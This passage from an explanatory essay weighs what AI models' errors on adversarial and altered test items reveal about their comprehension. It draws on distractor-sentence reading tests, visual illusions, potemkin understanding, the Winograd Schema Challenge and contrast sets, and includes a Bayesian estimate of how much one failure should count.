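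A person can notice grain and still recognize the dog, so these figures do not show how often people would misname the pictures. No one appears to have published a test of this for the attacks on the leading models of 2026. Veerabadran and colleagues' results suggest that errors would be rare for perturbations of 16 levels. However, their perturbations came from classifiers, and an attack built to transfer may leave more visible traces of its target in the image. Elsayed and colleagues observed in an informal check that a perturbed cat looked more like a dog when they computed the perturbation on more networks.

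A proper comparison gives people exactly the same task as the model. *Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models* (2026) uses this design, with 2,976 human judgements on cases generated to test four models. People see the altered picture and the model's prompt, then draw boxes around the requested objects. They can also reject the task if the picture or the prompt is unclear, which helps separate invalid items from mistakes by the model.

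Some alterations clearly affect both people and models, such as perturbations from robust classifiers, or shrinking the pictures with two overlapping texts until the outlines disappear. At full size, it was mainly the models that had trouble with the shaded text in those pictures.

Classic visual illusions are the reverse case, because they reliably mislead people. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, fins at the ends of a line make it look longer or shorter than it is. *Telling Is Not Seeing* (2026) compared models' answers with the quick choices of 256 people on ten types of illusion and found that most illusions rarely misled the models. One model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, matched the overall size of the human Müller-Lyer effect, but only outward fins misled it, whereas inward and outward fins both mislead people.

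Other models give the same answer as people, but perhaps for a different reason. *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026) tested two models from one developer. They often described how an illusion looks to people, yet answered correctly when asked about the physical facts. For some figures, they also gave the illusion answer for control images that do not mislead people. *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (Wang and Wang, 2026) likewise reports that models tend to call a classic illusion real even after someone has edited the picture to change it. This overstability suggests that the models recognize a famous figure and repeat what people say about it.

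The models in *Telling Is Not Seeing* had also learned how often each illusion misleads people. Telling a Gemini model to answer as a young adult raised its illusion effect on the same pictures from 20% to 84% of the human level. Similar error rates are therefore weak evidence that a model and a person process a picture in the same way.

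## What a wrong answer shows about comprehension

Some researchers conclude from errors like these that a model does not comprehend what it reads. For a reading test, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A system that comprehends a text does not change its answer because of an irrelevant sentence.
2. This system changed its answer because of an irrelevant sentence.
3. Therefore, this system does not comprehend the text.

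The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but the first premise, read strictly, would also imply that some people did not comprehend the text. Some of the crowdworkers who took Jia and Liang's test copied their answers from the added sentence, and nobody infers that they could not read. A more defensible premise is that a system that comprehends a text *seldom* changes its answer in this way. On that premise, one wrong answer proves nothing by itself, and its strength as evidence depends on how often good and bad readers would make the same mistake.

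### The case for pattern matching

Jia and Liang want tests that separate intelligent behaviour from "shallow pattern matching". Their best evidence is the consistency of the errors. Nearly all of them came from the added sentence, and a retrained model failed again when that sentence was moved. A program that looks for a near match to the question would behave like this, but a reader with occasional lapses would not.

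In *On Our Best Behaviour*, Levesque (2014) asks what it means when "cheap tricks" produce a good semblance of intelligent behaviour. He answers that the science of AI should study the behaviour itself, what it depends on, and how a system can achieve it. On this view, a distractor is useful because it helps reveal what a model's right answers depended on.

Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, describe an even clearer case. BERT, a language model from 2018, came close to human performance on a test of picking the statement that fits an argument. One argument says that felons should be allowed to vote, and that someone who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The model must choose between the statements that grand theft auto is a felony and that it is not. Another research group found that words such as "not"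 helped to predict the right option. When they changed the dataset to remove this cue, BERT did no better than guessing. The BiDAF ensemble still scored 46.9 with a distractor in Jia and Liang's test, so that result is weaker evidence against any real reading than BERT's drop to chance.

Bender and Koller made a stronger claim in 2020, that training on the form of language alone "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning" (quoted in Bowman 2021, *The Dangers of Underclaiming*). Bowman accepts this if meaning is the relation between language and something outside it, but he points out that the claim doesn't predict how well a model will do on text-only tasks. By this definition, a translation program that had built a detailed model of the world from text and used it to translate would still work without meaning. A wrong answer on AddSent is therefore not evidence for Bender and Koller's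 claim, and a perfect score would not refute it. The claim also doesn't support strong predictions about models trained on both pictures and text.

### Lapses and missing abilities

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) borrows a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested on that knowledge. For example, people sometimes say "I swimmed yesterday" although they know the right form. A system that has the relevant knowledge may likewise fail a test because of a limit on performance, such as poor memory or an unsuitable way of responding.

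Psychologists distinguish a missing ability from an obstacle to showing it by removing the obstacle and testing again. Infants drop toys without seeming to expect them to fall, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support, so they know something about gravity. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, perhaps because their vocal tracts are unsuitable. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim, who learned some words but never the grammar. His failure to learn grammar was better evidence of a missing ability than the failure to speak, because signing does not depend on the vocal tract.

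Firestone recommends the same approach for machines. Testers can give the machine human limits, give people the machine's limits, or adapt the task to each. In one study, people could recognize objects in small patches of a photograph until the patches shrank below a critical size, when their accuracy fell sharply. The accuracy of neural networks declined gradually. But the researchers had chosen the patches by testing people. When another group chose patches by testing networks, the networks' accuracy also fell sharply at a critical size.

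Other failures remain even when the test is fair. Nine image networks learned to judge whether one shape enclosed another, but hardly did better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. Firestone regards this as a deep difference between people and networks, because both had the same two possible answers and people found the task easy. The networks date from before 2020, so we can't infer from this result how current vision-language models would do.

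Performance limits are a weak explanation for the errors of the 2017 reading models, which had to copy an answer from a short paragraph, as the crowdworkers did. They are a better explanation when a model receives thousands of words of irrelevant documents, or a maths problem with an ambiguous clause. A tester could follow up by asking a model that answered "Jeff Dean" which game the sentence about him describes, and whether the original question is about that game. If it answers both correctly, it had the information it needed to reject the distractor but failed to use it.

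The first premise also depends on how well people do on the same tests. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns of "anthropofabulation", the bias of judging nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence. Tests without human scores, such as GSM-NoOp and NoisyBench, are open to this bias.

### Features that people do not use

Some apparent mistakes on altered pictures may be responses to real evidence. Ilyas and colleagues found predictive patterns in perturbations, and a classifier that responds to such a pattern has learned something true about its data.

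A pattern can be predictive and still mislead. A lens flare in a photograph is good evidence that a bright light was nearby, but a viewer who takes it for an object in the scene is mistaken. Some of the patterns that classifiers use may likewise be artefacts of how the networks process images. Whether or not they are, a model that calls a clear picture of a cat a deer is wrong, even if the patterns explain its answer and show that it is not random.

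### Different kinds of understanding

In a 2022 survey of 480 language researchers, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could, in principle, understand language in some non-trivial sense, and 49% disagreed. Mitchell and Krakauer, who report the survey, suggest that the two sides may need more than one concept of understanding. They describe human understanding as relying on compact mental models of causes, which people can use to predict, explain and imagine alternatives, while language models rely on an enormous number of statistical correlations.

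Mitchell and Krakauer leave open whether such correlations could ever serve the same purpose as human concepts and, if so, whether it would still make sense to call them "spurious". They suggest that AI may have produced new kinds of understanding, suited to different problems. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) proposes a framework that testers can adapt by varying the questions they ask and the answers and explanations they request.

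A defender of this view could excuse any failure by saying that the model understands in some other way. Testers can prevent this by stating which ability they are testing before they run the test. AddSent tests whether a model connects a statement to the right person, event and date. Failing it is evidence that the model lacks that ability, whatever else it can do, and the failure matters to anyone who wants correct answers from a document.

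### How far one failure should move an undecided reader

Jia and Liang's scores allow a rough estimate of how much one wrong answer shows about comprehension. On AddOneSent, which adds a distracting sentence to each passage, people's score fell from 92.6 to 89.2, a relative loss of 3.7%, while the BiDAF ensemble's fell from 80.0 to 46.9, a relative loss of 41.4%. We can treat these losses as the chance that a reader who answered a question correctly will get it wrong once the sentence is added.

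Now take an unknown system that gave the right answer before the sentence was added and a wrong one afterwards. Let $B$ be the hypothesis that it fails as often as the BiDAF ensemble, and $H$ the hypothesis that it fails as often as the human readers. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds before the test by the ratio of the two failure rates:

$$\frac{P(B \mid \text{error})}{P(H \mid \text{error})} = \frac{P(B)}{P(H)} \times \frac{P(\text{error} \mid B)}{P(\text{error} \mid H)} = \frac{0.5}{0.5} \times \frac{0.414}{0.037} \approx 11$$

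Odds of 11 to 1 are a probability of about 92%. One failure should therefore move an undecided reader from 50% to 92% in favour of $B$. This is a large shift, but the size depends on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Probability of $B$ after one failure |
|---|---|
| As above | 92% |
| The reader starts at 10% instead of 50% | 56% |
| People fail 8% of the time instead of 3.7% | 84% |
| Only errors copied from the added sentence count | 98% |

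The third row matters because the human scores are majority votes of three people, and one person working alone would probably make more mistakes. The 8% is only an illustration. The last row multiplies each failure rate by the share of errors that came from the added sentence (96.6% for the models and 27.3% for people). Jia and Liang measured these shares on AddSent rather than AddOneSent, so the 98% is approximate, but it shows that the kind of error matters.

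The calculation also counts each lost F1 point as a lost answer, which is only roughly true. Two independent failures would raise the odds to about 127 to 1, but failures on two paragraphs that exploit the same weakness are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

The most important assumption is that every system reads either like the crowdworkers or like BiDAF. The 92% is the probability that the system reads like BiDAF, not that it fails to comprehend. Concluding that it fails to comprehend requires separate evidence that BiDAF does not comprehend, and that evidence is the pattern of BiDAF's errors rather than their number.

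### Old failures and new models

The calculation compares people with a model from 2017. Bowman objects that later papers cited Jia and Liang's results as though they described current systems. In 2018 and 2019, developers began to train reading models on large amounts of general text first, and the scores rose quickly:

| Model | Year | SQuAD | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet ensemble | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
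| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

XLNet-Base lost about 13% of its score on AddOneSent. If someone thinks a system is equally likely to read like XLNet-Base or like the human readers, seeing it fail once should make them only 79% confident that it reads like XLNet-Base. A single failure is weaker evidence that a system doesn't read like a human when the alternative is a better model.

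The delay between a model's release and the publication of tests on it makes this mistake easy to make. Bowman looked at ten randomly chosen papers from a 2021 conference that analyzed language models trained on general text. None tested a model released after summer 2019, and five tested only BERT. He proposes that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the testers designed the test to trick that model or a similar one.

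If testers keep only the items that a model gets wrong, the model scores 0% on them however capable it is. Bowman adds that even a careful person could score 0% on some selections of items, because people disagree about some answers. The calculation above would be invalid for such a test, but it works better for AddOneSent, where Jia and Liang picked the added sentence at random.

Bowman's criticism does not show that newer models have overcome the problem. But we can infer little about the strongest models of 2026 from the 2017 results without scores for those models on comparable items.

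### Right answers from a model that errs unlike people

A student who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get many haiku questions wrong in the same way, so a short exam can expose the mistake. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that human exams work only because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. If models misunderstand them in other ways, they may pass the exam without understanding the concept.

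In their formal version, $X$ contains all the definitions and examples that bear on a concept. An interpretation is a function $f$ that marks each of them as valid or invalid, and $f^*$ is the correct one. A keystone $S$ is a smallest set of questions that only a person with the correct interpretation can answer. If $F_h$ contains all the interpretations that people hold, then

$$f \in F_h \;\text{ and }\; f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; f = f^*$$

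A model has "potemkin understanding" of a concept if it correctly answers a full set of questions that would show that a person understood the concept, but gets other questions about the concept wrong. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then correctly said that the words did not rhyme.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the time when asked to write an example of it and 40% of the time when asked to edit one. When asked to recognize examples, they were wrong about 28% of the time. The published failure rate for this task is 55% because it uses a scale where guessing counts as 100%.

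The BiDAF ensemble fits this account. A person who scored 80 on ordinary SQuAD paragraphs, as it did, would probably be a fairly good reader, and few people who read that well would lose two fifths of their score because of one irrelevant sentence. The account also weakens the argument from failure. A strange error by a person suggests that they lack certain other abilities too. If a model's abilities do not go together as a person's do, the same error is poor evidence that the model lacks those other abilities.

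Mancoridis and colleagues address the objection that a correct definition is too little evidence of understanding, since many students can recite a formula they cannot use. They therefore also required correct answers to several questions about examples, but this improved the models' later results only modestly. Their standard was strict, however, because a concept counted as understood only if the model answered ten further questions correctly. A person who gets each question right 95% of the time would get all ten right only about 60% of the time.

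The other objection is that people might fail the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of errors that no one who understood the concept would make, but they did not measure how people do on the full set. Firestone's distinction suggests a further reply. Under the formal definition, a single wrong judgement means that $f \neq f^*$, so an occasional slip counts as a misunderstanding, even though people who have the concept also make slips.

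An automatic version of the test raises another doubt. A model writes new questions about a concept, answers them and grades its own answers. In one example, Claude 3.5 correctly called two people third cousins, then failed to agree with its own answer. Mancoridis and colleagues call the failure rate a lower bound, because a mistake in either answering or grading reveals a misunderstanding. But the rates do not match those from a simpler check, in which models produced an example of a concept and later judged whether it was one. Gemini 2.0 had one of the lowest failure rates on the simpler check (0.09) and the highest on the automatic test (0.86), while GPT-4o had 0.64 on the simpler check and 0.46 on the automatic test. It is unlikely that both tests measure how well a model understands concepts in general.

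### Why passing is also weak evidence

The same calculation applies to a right answer. If the unknown system keeps its right answer after the sentence is added, the ratio is 0.586/0.963, or about 0.61. A reader who gave $B$ a probability of 50% should lower it only to 38%, because even the BiDAF ensemble usually keeps its right answers. About five such passes cancel one failure. A model may also pass without using the passage or picture.

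The Winograd Schema Challenge, which Levesque proposed in 2011, shows how a test can lose its meaning as models improve. It uses pairs of sentences with a small difference that changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The piano does not fit through the door because it is too wide," "it" refers to the piano, but changing "wide" to "narrow" makes "it" refer to the door. Choosing correctly seems to require common sense. In *What can go wrong with the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Davis (2015) hoped that the challenge would turn researchers away from learning from large collections of text and back to the basic problems of common-sense reasoning.

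Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz report in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16* that none of the six systems got past the first round of the first contest in 2016. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues report in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that by 2019 several language models had scored above 90% after training on similar problems. The winning systems used the approach that Davis had hoped to discourage. Either learning from text can produce some common sense or the test did not require it, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

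### Pairs of items with different right answers

An adversarial example keeps the right answer the same, so a model can pass by repeating its earlier answer. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, recommend small edits that usually change the right answer. A contrast set consists of such edited versions of one test item. In one item, the model must judge whether a sentence about a picture of two similarly coloured dogs face to face is true. Changing "two" to "three" or "dogs" to "cats" makes the sentence false. Experts write the edits without using a model, so that the items do not depend on one model's weaknesses.

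Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets and tested models that were strong at the time. For four of the datasets, researchers who had not written the edits also answered at least 100 original items and an edited version of each. "Whole set right" is the share of sets in which the model answered the original and every edited version correctly.

| Task and model | Model, original | Model, edited | Whole set right | People, original | People, edited |
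|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of a film review (BERT) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| Whether a view supports a claim (RoBERTa) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| Who or what a passage refers to (XLNet) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| Applying a passage to a new situation (RoBERTa) | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 76.0 | 73.0 |

The models lost more points than people did on every task. People lost 6.8 points on the third task, so some of the edited items were probably harder or less clear than the originals.

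The clearest example of what these pairs can reveal is a test of grammar. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the last phrase describes the talks. In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it describes the demanding. A program that analyzes sentence structure and does very well on a standard test got both versions right for only 17.3% of 150 such pairs. Gardner and colleagues conclude that it mostly relied on the words before "with" and hardly used the phrase after it, which is a case of overstability.

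Pairs whose answers always differ have a gap of their own. When there are only two possible answers, an oversensitive model that switches at every edit would pass whenever its first answer was right. Testers can close this gap by including edits that keep the right answer. The earlier rain example can provide both kinds of edit. The paragraph describes water that "falls under gravity", and the tester adds "Apple blossom falls under strong wind." The tester then asks what makes rain fall, and separately what makes apple blossom fall. Three simple rules would do as follows:

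| Rule | Rain, no added sentence | Rain, sentence added | Blossom, sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the words after the first "falls under" | right | right | wrong |
| Give the words after the last "falls under" | right | wrong | right |
| Find the sentence about the thing in the question | right | right | right |

A distractor test alone would catch only the second rule. The question about blossom also catches the first, which resembles the habit of ignoring the last sentence that Jia and Liang suspected in their retrained model. The third rule passes every item, but it is still simple and would fail if the paragraph called the rain "it". A tester could add an item with a pronoun, but a slightly better rule would pass that too. Gardner and colleagues accept that contrast sets can show that a model goes wrong near a test item but not that it would handle every similar item correctly,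 because nobody can write all the possible edits.
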